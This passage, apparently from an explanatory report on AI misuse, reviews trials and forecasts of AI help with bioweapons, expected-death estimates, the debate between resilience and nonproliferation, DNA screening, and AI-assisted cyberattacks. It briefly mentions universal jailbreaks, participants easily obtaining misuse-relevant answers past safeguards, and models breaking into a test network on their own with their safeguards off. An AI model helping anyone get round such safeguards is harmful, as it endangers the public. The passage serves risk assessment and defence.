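The AI group did better on some other measures. In one core task, growing human cells, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 stages of the procedures the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

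Because so few people finished, the trial's main result is weak evidence that AI doesn't help. If the models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* concedes that nobody yet knows whether trials like this one overestimate or underestimate the real effect. Real attackers would have to find their own materials and laboratory without attracting attention, which Active Site's participants did not have to do. On the other hand, participants had only 156 hours, spread over eight weeks. In a survey that Righetti used, experts' answers implied that 63% of the science graduates who eventually succeeded in making a virus would have worked at it for at least a year.

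Smaller laboratory trials are inconclusive. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares uplift studies on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, lists an eight-person trial by Anthropic that found no evidence of uplift. It also lists a ten-person pilot from 2025 in which the AI group did somewhat better, but each group had only five people, so one lucky participant could have changed the result.

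### Tests on a computer

AI models look much more impressive on written tests than in hands-on laboratory work. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness, wrote the Virology Capabilities Test to measure the practical knowledge that virologists use when an experiment goes wrong. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems.

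People with no training also score much better when they can use AI. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets, including SecureBio's test. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so this doesn't mean that the novices had gained expert knowledge of virology. The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help.

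Zhang and colleagues also asked participants about safeguards. Nearly 90% reported little difficulty in getting information that could be relevant to misuse.

Developers mostly test whether a model improves people's written plans. In Anthropic's 2025 trial, Claude Opus 4 improved participants' results by a factor of 2.53, and the smaller Sonnet 4 by 1.70. Anthropic ran two more trials on Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Biologists with PhDs earned about 64% of the available marks with AI and 37% with only the internet, but the assessors considered none of the plans fully workable.

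Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) instead examines whether the company's new Beam model gave novices more help than Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. Reflection wanted to know how much risk the release would add. This is a good question, but the trial was too small for a statistically significant answer, and nobody tried the resulting plans in a laboratory. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

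### How both results can be true

A model can answer virology questions better than a virologist and still be of little use to a student who has never grown a cell. Experts wrote the test questions in technical language and included the relevant details, whereas a novice has to notice what went wrong, describe it to the model, and recognise a bad answer. Hong and colleagues found that the models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the core tasks, and that participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a technique is easier to copy after seeing it.

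Help with one step also does little for the whole project when other steps remain hard. Suppose AI makes people 25% more likely to grow cells successfully, as it seemed to in the trial, and affects nothing else. The share who complete all three core tasks would then rise from 6.6% to about 8.2%. In a group of 77, that is about one extra person, too few for a trial of this size to detect.

Under these explanations, the effects could still be much larger among people who already have some training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with basic university biology may gain more than novices because they can ask better questions and check the answers. Most of the biosecurity experts whom Transformer interviewed were more worried about sophisticated attackers than about novices. An unhappy researcher might need help with only one unfamiliar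 step, while an undergraduate might need help with all of them.

Another reason for caution is that participants in Active Site's trial mostly used older models, such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and got GPT-5 only for the last weeks. Anthropic has since judged that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It thinks Mythos 5 falls short of its threshold for help with novel weapons, but says this judgement is much less clear than it was for earlier models. The research group MCNAIR reviewed Anthropic's similar assessment of the later Mythos 5.1 and asked for larger human trials and independent risk assessments.

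The best laboratory evidence concerns models more than a year old, and the evidence on newer models comes mostly from written tests. GovAI recommends a new randomised trial every six months, because a careful trial takes too long to finish between the end of a model's training and its release.

### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. They estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on SecureBio's test.

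Most participants thought this would not happen until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that o3 could already do it in April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that the risk was already five times their baseline.

The survey also asked how safeguards would change the risk. The median expert put it at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and at 0.4% if developers also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to check customers and orders. These measures would remove about nine-tenths of the risk added by AI. But the experts were also told to assume that leading models would not have open weights, and the survey doesn't show how much of the reduction would remain if they did.

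A later survey gives a lower estimate. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the results of Active Site's trial. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were the least accurate, forecasting 30% and 40%. After 65 of the forecasters learned the true results, their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said the risk would be 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that AI raised the success rate from 5% to 25%.

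Forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI would pass virology tests and overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory. The 1.5% estimate depends on the test scores reflecting how much AI helps in practice, and the trial weakens that assumption, at least for novices. But the drop to 0.2% is small, and 39 of the 65 forecasters kept their estimate or raised it. This seems reasonable given how little the trial could detect and how quickly the models were changing.

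Both surveys cover human-caused outbreaks, and Parry and colleagues explicitly include laboratory accidents. They also count an outbreak that does $1 trillion of damage even if it kills fewer than 100,000 people. The risk from deliberate misuse of AI is therefore only part of their 0.2%.

A survey of 272 researchers by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland produced a much higher estimate. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, the researchers saw a 12% chance of a catastrophe by 2030 from AI-enabled weapons and mass harm, even with efforts to reduce the risk. That would be around 3% a year. But the category includes more than biological attacks, and $100 billion of damage counts as a catastrophe even if nobody dies, so an attack about ten times as costly as NotPetya would qualify.

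### Expected deaths per year

Multiplying the annual chance of an epidemic by the number of deaths it would cause gives the expected deaths per year. The surveys give only a minimum size for the epidemic, so the result depends heavily on how much larger it would be. The following figures use death tolls of 100,000, 2.5 million (Righetti's best estimate), and 20 million (roughly the toll of COVID-19).

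| Forecast | Annual chance | 100,000 deaths | 2.5 million deaths | 20 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' baseline in 2025 | 0.3% | 300 | 7,500 | 60,000 |
| AI matches top virologists | 1.5% | 1,500 | 37,500 | 300,000 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza | 1.25% | 1,250 | 31,250 | 250,000 |
| The same, with safeguards and DNA screening | 0.4% | 400 | 10,000 | 80,000 |
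| Forecast after Active Site's trial | 0.2% | 200 | 5,000 | 40,000 |
| A future trial finds fivefold uplift | 0.7% | 700 | 17,500 | 140,000 |

The answer in this comparison varies by a factor of 7.5 depending on the choice of forecast and by a factor of 200 depending on the assumed size of the epidemic.

Righetti's own estimate for lone wolves is 2,000 expected deaths a year without further help from AI. He also considers models that help people plan an attack and enable an extra 10% of science graduates to make influenza virus. With no new safeguards, he estimates that such models would raise the annual chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths to 14,000 a year. By his figures, each attempt would be about three and a half times as likely to cause an epidemic, and he assumes the better odds would lead about twice as many people to try.

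If AI also helped people find more dangerous viruses, his estimate would reach 52,000 deaths a year, mostly because he raises his figure for deaths per epidemic from 2.5 million to 10 million.

Six experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed Righetti's work. Their median estimates were 2,000 deaths a year without the extra AI help and 8,000 with it. These estimates give his work some support, but the reviewers had read his draft before making them. Righetti also co-authored both Active Site's trial and the 2025 survey, so these sources are less independent than they look.

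His estimate of 2,000 is the median of many simulations, 90% of which fall between 146 and 35,000. A few simulations with enormous death tolls greatly raise the average but barely affect the median. If the results follow a log-normal curve, the average is about four times the median. The average is the better figure for comparing this risk with car crashes or malaria.

### The inputs that matter most

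Righetti multiplies his inputs, so doubling any one of them for every group doubles the result. The most important inputs are therefore the most uncertain ones. For science graduates, his ranges for the number of people and for the chance that a release becomes an epidemic each span a factor of 4. His range for laboratory success spans a factor of 40, and his ranges for the share of people who would try and for the number of deaths each span a factor of 100.

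Laboratory trials measure success rates, so even a perfect trial would not narrow the two widest ranges. Righetti found that raising the graduates' laboratory success rate alone from 1% to 10% kept expected deaths below 10,000 a year. When he instead assumed that one graduate in a million tried each year, about 33 times his best estimate, expected deaths stayed below 33,000. Making both changes raised the figure above 100,000.

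This makes the interaction between motive and ability especially important, but it is very hard to study. Righetti found about two science graduates in 30 years of records who might have tried to cause an epidemic if they had been able to. Intelligence agencies may know of more. But even a complete list of past attempts wouldn't show how many people would try once they believed an AI model could get them through the difficult parts.

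The estimates also suggest that researchers have tested the wrong people. In Righetti's calculation, about 70% of the attack risk currently comes from the 150,000 people with PhDs in laboratory biology, who are few but much more capable. Science graduates would account for more of the risk than they do only if AI provided the large uplift he imagines. Active Site's trial measured how AI affects beginners, and GovAI wants researchers to start designing trials with experts now.

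## The argument that society can recover from most AI misuse

How many people an epidemic kills depends partly on how soon doctors notice it, whether nurses have masks, and how quickly factories can make a vaccine. AI developers control none of these things. Kapoor and Narayanan think that governments should put most of their effort into these defenses, and that restricting access to AI models is a poor substitute.

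### The exchange over "normal technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the two computer scientists predict that AI will change society much as electricity and the internet did, over decades and through many separate adjustments. They accept that the risk of bioweapons is real, but they don't think AI should change how governments deal with it. Information about bioweapons was already online, so they consider bioterrorism no more an AI risk than an internet risk.

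In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson called this essay one of the wisest he had read about AI, then asked what would follow if it was wrong. He agreed that AI's effects on jobs and growth had looked normal so far. He was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons, because AI models develop abilities that even their developers don't foresee. He thought this could justify "extraordinary" rules to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

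Kapoor and Narayanan replied that such rules have serious drawbacks. They call an intervention extraordinary if it restricts people because of harm that hasn't happened yet, burdens companies that aren't the wrongdoers, or bypasses the normal democratic process. An intervention can do all three, and the more of them it does, the stronger its justification should be.

Kapoor and Narayanan point to past restrictions that look mistaken today. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to publish bomb-making instructions online. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the encryption controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Nuclear nonproliferation has worked better, but it took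 decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and it relied on enriched uranium being hard to get. AI has no comparable bottleneck. They therefore want supporters of extraordinary measures to say where they would stop, such as whether they would ban open-weight models, license every new release, or restrict where AI researchers can travel.

Their own alternative, resilience, rests on two examples that work differently. Better software brought computer worms under control, but only after early worms had succeeded and society had learned from them. The obstacles they propose against biological attacks, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, have to work before the pathogen spreads. The history of worms is good evidence that governments can make a technology safer without restricting it, but it doesn't show that society could tolerate an initial failure to stop a pathogen.

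Their account of how technology spreads also creates a problem for their argument about misuse. They argue that large organisations take years to adopt new tools, but acknowledge that attackers don't have to wait for an organisation to change its habits. If they are right about both, AI will help attackers before it helps many of the hospitals, schools and power companies that most need protection.

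### Anticipation and resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky described the choice behind this debate in *Searching for Safety* (1988). A society can anticipate dangers, by predicting and preventing them, or it can be resilient, by coping with dangers once they appear and learning to recover. Wildavsky thought governments relied far too much on anticipation. He argued that most of the dangers they guard against never arrive, and that the money they spend on these isn't available for dangers nobody foresaw. He also argued that they lose the safety that new technology would have brought.

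Wildavsky made an exception for dangers that are predictable and have fairly safe remedies, and gave vaccines as an example. AI-assisted bioterrorism only partly fits, because nobody can predict when an attack will come or which pathogen it will involve. But by his test, stockpiling masks is a better form of anticipation than withholding AI models from biologists, because the masks do almost no harm if no attack comes, whereas withholding the models might delay a cure.

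*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts these measures in more detail. It follows a harm through five stages: someone develops an AI capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it harmfully, that use does initial harm, and the harm leads to wider damage. Safeguards and release restrictions act on the first two stages. The paper calls measures that act on the other three "adaptation", and divides them into avoidance, defence and remedy.

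Suppose a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into revealing passwords. The company may avoid the attack by making its employees' names harder to find. It can defend against the attack by training staff to recognise such emails. If the criminal gets in anyway, false documents on the company's servers are a remedy because they can make the stolen files less useful. Against a pathogen, DNA screening is avoidance, protective equipment is a defence, and treatment for the sick is a remedy.

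People often use "resilience" for all of these, which makes recovery sound easier than it is. A society could have excellent DNA screening and still be bad at ending an epidemic.

Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as society's capacity to keep identifying risks, choosing responses, and checking whether those responses work. They warn that this process can be slow, since societies took decades to act on the dangers of smoking after they were widely known. Some harms might also become permanent if they go uncontrolled even briefly. They therefore want adaptation to complement restrictions on AI, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan mostly want it to replace them.

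### What society can restore

How much a society can recover depends on the type of harm:

| Harm | What people can restore | What they can only limit | What they cannot restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud and scams | Money and card numbers | The number of victims | Usually little, if someone refunds the money |
| Theft of secret files | Control of the computers | Further copying | Secrecy |
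| Ransomware or destructive malware | Computers and backed-up data | The length of the disruption | The lives of patients who die because of it |
| Attack on a power grid | Electricity, though large transformers can take over a year to replace | The area and length of the blackout | The lives of people who die during it |
| Epidemic | Most economic activity | Spread and duration | The lives of everyone it kills |

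The argument is easiest to make for fraud. AI can write convincing scam emails in any language, but email filters and browser warnings stop many scams whether a person or an AI wrote them, and banks can often return the money. Some victims get nothing back, especially if they approved the transfer themselves, but their losses are a stronger reason to improve refunds than to restrict access to AI models.

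### Cyberattacks in late 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs much of the web, including sites built with WordPress. In October 2026, its developers were preparing to fix two flaws that would let an attacker run commands on a web server without a password. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (The Next Web, 2026). The plan was to announce the flaws with the fixes, but details leaked. PHP's developers released the patches on 21 October, according to *5 Things To Know About 'Critical' PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026).

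The first known attempt to exploit the flaws came on 17 October, days before the patches, and mass activity began shortly after their release, according to Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026). Attackers can also use a published patch to find the flaw, and many servers ran outdated versions of PHP. Some operators first had to find out whether they used PHP, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, TechTarget reported in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

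Five days after the patches, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass break-ins. This was a success for Kapoor and Narayanan's approach, because AI helped defenders find the flaws and operators could protect their servers with a free download. It was also uncomfortably close, and nobody knows how many attackers got in undetected.

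The UK AI Security Institute's latest tests are less encouraging. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes attacks on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security than the institute's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's two newest models compromised it in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and that the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

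The test had no security team to notice the intruder, a setup error gave the models a head start, and the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. So it doesn't show that a member of the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a well-defended company. But it makes the PHP emergency less reassuring. Operators dealt with PHP by fixing two known flaws, and a model that can find its own way through a network may not need those flaws. Many small organisations also have nobody watching their networks at night, so the lack of active defenders is fairly realistic for them.

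Real attacks have so far been less sophisticated. In September 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers. But Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) notes that software makers were issuing patches at record rates and nobody had observed a similar rise in attacks. By late November this had changed. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that AI-assisted attacks had been rising since September, often using cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to hosted ones. The attackers were exploiting old weaknesses, and the NCSC said standard security practices still worked.

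The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, blamed "vulnerabilities that have been tolerated for far too long", as quoted in Martin's *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months* (2026). Companies had tolerated them because attackers lacked the time to find and exploit most of them. AI greatly reduces the time needed, so a level of security that was reasonable in 2024 may not be reasonable now. But Horne also said that AI was helping defenders find and fix vulnerabilities faster than ever. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in one month.

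Most of the damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks should be recoverable. Even after the NotPetya attack, companies rebuilt their networks. The main exceptions are attacks that cut off medical care, power or water for long enough to kill people, and attacks on so many organisations at once that there aren't enough specialists to repair all their systems.

### What ended and what didn't after COVID-19

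Health services can sometimes stop an epidemic without a vaccine. In 2003 they ended the first SARS epidemic by isolating patients and tracing their contacts, after about 8,000 people had caught the disease and 774 had died. Acting early helps greatly because, if cases double every five days, health services that respond a month earlier face about one sixty-fourth as many cases.

COVID-19 was harder to contain because people could spread it before they felt ill. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Britain authorised a vaccine less than 11 months later, a record for a new disease. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic contributed to about 4.5 million deaths in 2020, several million of them before the vaccine was authorised.

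Oliver Watson and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, estimated that vaccines prevented 19.8 million of the 31.4 million deaths that would otherwise have occurred in that year. By their estimate, 11.6 million people still died, even though vaccination was one of the greatest successes of any emergency response.

The economy recovered much better. World output fell by about 3% in 2020 and passed its previous level in 2021. Someone who measures recovery by output, or by whether governments and hospitals still function, can fairly say that the world recovered from COVID-19. Society got a second attempt, but that does not make the loss tolerable or justify accepting a similar loss from a preventable attack.

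A deadlier pathogen could also damage the means of recovery. Vaccine factories, hospitals and food deliveries depend on people willing to leave home for work. COVID-19 killed well under 1% of the people it infected, and most essential workers kept working, but nobody knows how many would have done so if it had killed a third of those infected.

### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, agrees that a single AI-assisted attack could be catastrophic. But in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* she argues that governments can't keep dangerous capabilities away from attackers indefinitely, and should prepare before those capabilities spread.

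Her argument starts with a leading developer spending a huge sum to train a model with a new ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen. At first, hardly anyone else can build such a model, but better training methods and cheaper chips then reduce the cost of matching it. Bernardi and colleagues give GPT-3 as an early example. The computing needed to train it cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later a company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price.

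Toner distinguishes the frontier from a fixed level of capability. Training the most advanced models will always be expensive, so governments can monitor the few companies that do it. But a novice who wants to make a pathogen only needs a model that is good enough. Toner asks readers to imagine that nuclear bombs needed less uranium each year. Eventually anyone with a large plot of land would have enough in the soil, and governments would have to monitor all of them.

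Toner calls the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability the adaptation buffer. During this period, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Power companies could use the time to rework their security, and governments could use it to expand DNA screening, stockpile protective equipment, improve disease monitoring, and fund vaccines that work against many related viruses. Toner offers these as rough ideas, since she isn't an expert in power grid security or biosecurity.

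Governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of the capability with limited restrictions, which Toner supports, and by starting to prepare before the capability exists if tests show that it is coming. She thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, based on OpenAI's warning in 2025 that its models were close to doing so. The laboratory trial that summer found much weaker evidence of such help, but preparing in response to a false alarm would still have left the world better equipped for natural epidemics.

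Toner's plan needs safeguards to provide a buffer only until society has better defences. But an attacker with a universal jailbreak doesn't have to wait for the capability to spread, so for that person the buffer ends as soon as the jailbreak works.

### Three to seven months

The lag between the best hosted models and the best open-weight ones roughly indicates how long the buffer lasts. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated a gap of about three months in early December 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute found a shorter gap in its cyber tests than the six to ten months it had measured in 2025, but cautioned that open-weight models might not match the most recent jumps as quickly.

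None of these estimates measures how well models help with laboratory work. They also start when the public can use the better model, so a developer that warns governments while it is still testing a model privately gives them extra time. Still, three to seven months is much less than most biological defences need:

| Defence | How long it takes | What governments can do beforehand |
|---|---|---|
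| Patching a known software flaw | Days or weeks, and much longer on neglected machines | Keep track of what software they run |
| Updating DNA screening software | Months in the best-known case | Test it for gaps |
| Authorising a vaccine for a new virus | Almost 11 months for COVID-19, with an international target of 100 days | Fund research and spare factory capacity |
| Giving half the world a first dose | About another 11 months for COVID-19 | Plan manufacturing and distribution |
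| Supplying protective equipment | Days from a full warehouse, or many months if factories have to expand | Fill the warehouse |

In March 2020, US officials said the national stockpile held only about 1% of the masks the country would need in a severe pandemic. A government can stock enough masks before an attack, but it can't finish a vaccine for a virus it has never seen. The target of developing a vaccine within 100 days would therefore help only if researchers and factories were ready when the outbreak began.

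Suppose a country needs a year to fill its warehouses and expand DNA screening. If open-weight models are seven months behind the frontier, it has to start five months before the capability first appears there, or nine months before if the gap is only three months. When the gap is short, forecasting contributes more to the buffer than the delay does.

*The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) similarly compares defending software with defending against pathogens. Anthropic gave some software companies early access to its Mythos model, which was unusually good at finding security flaws, and they may have needed only a few weeks to patch their products. Vaccines, stockpiles and resilient infrastructure take much longer to build. Leicht and Phillips-Robins consider perfect resilience to pathogens nearly impossible, so they would build these defences and keep safeguards on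 AI models.

### An open-weight release cannot be undone

Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that once a developer publishes a dangerous open-weight model, policymakers might be unable to fix the mistake. This is an argument for delay under Arrow and Fisher's reasoning about irreversible decisions.

How much the delay achieves depends on what else people can download. The first open-weight model that can help a novice through the hard parts of making a pathogen would largely end the buffer for that capability. A tenth model with the same ability would add very little risk, so withholding it would mostly hurt honest users. The first release is therefore especially important, and one careless developer anywhere could end the buffer for everyone.

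Kapoor and Narayanan see another danger in restricting open-weight models. If a few companies supply nearly all AI, one flaw can affect everyone who relies on them, just as worms spread easily when most computers ran Windows. Open models also let more researchers look for problems and more defenders build their own tools. These benefits are substantial for cybersecurity, but the argument is less persuasive for the small part of biology that deals with making dangerous pathogens. Few defenders there need an unrestricted model, and a developer can give private access to those who do.

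### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

An AI model can explain how to make a virus, but it can't supply the DNA. Some companies make DNA from sequences that customers send them. Those that screen their orders compare each sequence with a database of dangerous pathogens and toxins, check who the customer is, and have a specialist review anything suspicious.

In 2025, researchers showed that flaws in screening can be found and fixed like those in software. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues used AI to redesign known harmful proteins on a computer. Screening programs missed many of the new versions because their sequences no longer closely resembled the originals. The team warned officials and screening companies before publishing, as software security researchers do, and helped develop a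 patch. The updated programs caught about 97% of the versions the team thought most likely to work. The team published its results but let a biosecurity organisation decide who could see the sensitive details.

This is an encouraging example of penetrate and patch in biology. It went well partly because the people who found the gap wanted to close it. The proteins also couldn't spread from person to person, and the team never made them, so nobody had to recover from an attack. If an attacker had found the gap first, a patch would have stopped later orders, but the attacker would have kept any DNA that had already arrived.

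Screening also works only if nearly every company does it well. In a test that the FBI approved, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology obtained fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 36 of 38 companies. US rules from 2024 required federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screened, but did not cover many other customers. In May 2025, the Trump administration ordered officials to replace those rules.

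### The case for nonproliferation

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) takes the opposite approach. In it, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argue that governments should keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, much as they do with nuclear material. Toner summarises their plan as tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from theft, and building safeguards into the models.

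The case for restrictions rests largely on how long it takes to build defences against biological attacks. An attacker needs one pathogen that works, whereas defenders may need masks, vaccines and working hospitals for billions of people. If those defences will take years, even an expensive restriction that some attackers would evade could be worth having.

Toner replies that restrictions become less effective and more intrusive as capabilities get cheaper. Chip tracking can limit who builds the enormous computing clusters that frontier models require, but it can't stop someone from running a small model on eight chips in a basement. She objects only to relying on the three measures indefinitely. She also suspects that many supporters of nonproliferation really want a delay of a year or two, which is close to what she wants.

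The disagreement is therefore smaller than the labels suggest. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that government testing before a model's release could give defenders time to prepare. They differ from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang mainly over how long restrictions can last and how much freedom people should give up to prolong them.

Toner concedes that adaptation could fail. A new technique might suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much more dangerous, leaving society no time to adapt. Power companies might be unable to improve their security in time. If AI progress brought several new threats within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, she would be pessimistic about society's ability to cope. She still thinks preparing is a better use of effort than tightening access.

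### Critics of "AI as Normal Technology"

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to how Kapoor and Narayanan handle uncertainty. They call a risk "speculative" if further research might show that it is zero, and they don't trust anyone's estimate of its probability. The AI Futures Project compares this with a debate about COVID-19 in early March 2020. Some people extrapolated from the growth in cases and expected a pandemic. Others replied that this forecast required unproven assumptions and that such disasters are rare. Waiting for proof would have used up the time when preparation was most valuable.

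The comparison is fair as a warning, but Kapoor and Narayanan used "speculative" to describe AI systems that turn against people, not bioterrorism, which they want governments to prepare for. Their distrust of probabilities causes a different problem, because a government that refuses to estimate the chance of an engineered epidemic has no good way to decide whether to buy ten million masks or ten billion.

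Another critic, in *ai is not normal technology*, argues that biological weapons are the most concrete catastrophic risk from AI, because a model can make them easier to build without acting on its own. That may be right, but it doesn't settle whether to spend the next dollar on safeguards or vaccines. The critic also accepts that Kapoor and Narayanan's conclusions about resilience may hold despite these objections. If AI is abnormal and will spread anyway, strong defences become more important.

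### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom challenges this argument more fundamentally in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing new technology to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white or grey, meaning beneficial or mixed. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

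Bostrom imagines that physicists had discovered how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Hardly anyone wants to destroy a city, but in a world of billions, some people do, and they would destroy cities faster than societies could rebuild them. He hypothesizes that continued invention will eventually produce something that makes devastation extremely likely unless societies become much better at preventing individual crimes and at cooperating globally. He defines devastation as a disaster at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population. Today that would be about 1.2 billion people, or roughly 60 times the death toll of COVID-19.

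If Nick Bostrom is right that a future technology could be a "black ball", meaning one that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, the history of computer worms and encryption is less reassuring than it looks. Society has always adapted to new technology, but it has never faced a black ball. Aaron Wildavsky's case for trial and error holds only if people survive the errors.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis doesn't show that AI-assisted biology is a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Present evidence suggests that making a pathogen is still much harder than building the glass-and-metal bomb in his thought experiment. Bostrom considers constant surveillance of everyone as a remedy, but acknowledges that it could help a tyrant stay in power. How dangerous a technology is depends partly on a society's defences, so adaptation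 can sometimes reduce the danger. DNA screening and better ventilation could do this for AI-assisted biology without watching people in their homes.

### Defences that governments haven't built

Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have neglected resilience. Their 2025 essay repeats a long-standing complaint that governments massively underinvest in preventing pandemics, and their reply to Thompson calls the US record underwhelming. Resilience requires funding from legislators and years of cooperation among many agencies, companies and local governments, whereas a president can take just an afternoon to order a company to withdraw a model. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that if governments don't invest heavily now, they will be forced into restrictions that cost more and work less well.

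Computer security is neglected in the same way. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed, and calls for urgent investment. Companies and officials have known about most of these weaknesses for years.

The case for resilience is stronger as advice to governments than as a reason for developers to relax. A developer deciding whether to publish a model has to consider the masks, vaccines and screening that already exist, because it can't take the model back if governments never provide more.

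## What a guarantee against catastrophic misuse would require

If a society lacks the masks, vaccines and screening to contain an attack, safeguards have to prevent it. A developer might promise that fewer than one attempt in 100,000 will succeed, but it would need evidence for this before any serious attacker tried. Engineers who design nuclear weapons and airliners have had to produce such evidence for more than half a century. AI developers can borrow some of their methods, but the most important ones depend on conditions that AI misuse doesn't meet.

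### One in a million and one in a billion

In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and its two nuclear bombs fell to the ground. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* recounts that the breakup and fall damaged or activated three of one bomb's four safety mechanisms. A single low-voltage switch prevented a nuclear explosion. An engineer who reviewed the accident pointed out that other bombs had flown with the same switch already enabled.

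In 1968 Carl Walske, a senior Pentagon official, set the limits that US weapon designers still follow. In normal storage and handling, the chance that faulty components cause a nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over a bomb's lifetime. In a crash, fire or other accident, it must not exceed one in a million. An earlier Defense Department study recommended a limit of 1 in 125 per year for atomic bombs, on the assumption that the public would accept accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters.

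Walske also ended a confusion about units. According to Weaver, agencies had quoted probabilities without making clear whether they meant one weapon or all of them, or one year or a weapon's lifetime. AI developers could easily make the same mistake. If a model answered a billion requests a day and its safeguards failed on one request in a billion, they would fail about once a day.

Aviation's best-known target is also one in a billion, but per flight hour. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US regulator's guidance to aircraft manufacturers, traces the figure to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that the aircraft's own systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore wanted catastrophic system failures to occur less than once in 10 million hours. They assumed that such a failure could happen in at most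 100 ways and divided the limit equally among them, which left one in a billion for each.

### What testing can show

Suppose a developer runs n trials of its safeguards, and each trial independently has the same probability p of failure. The chance of no failures is (1 − p)^n. If this chance is below 5% for some value of p, a clean result rules out that value with 95% confidence. The boundary is where

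(1 − p)^n = 0.05

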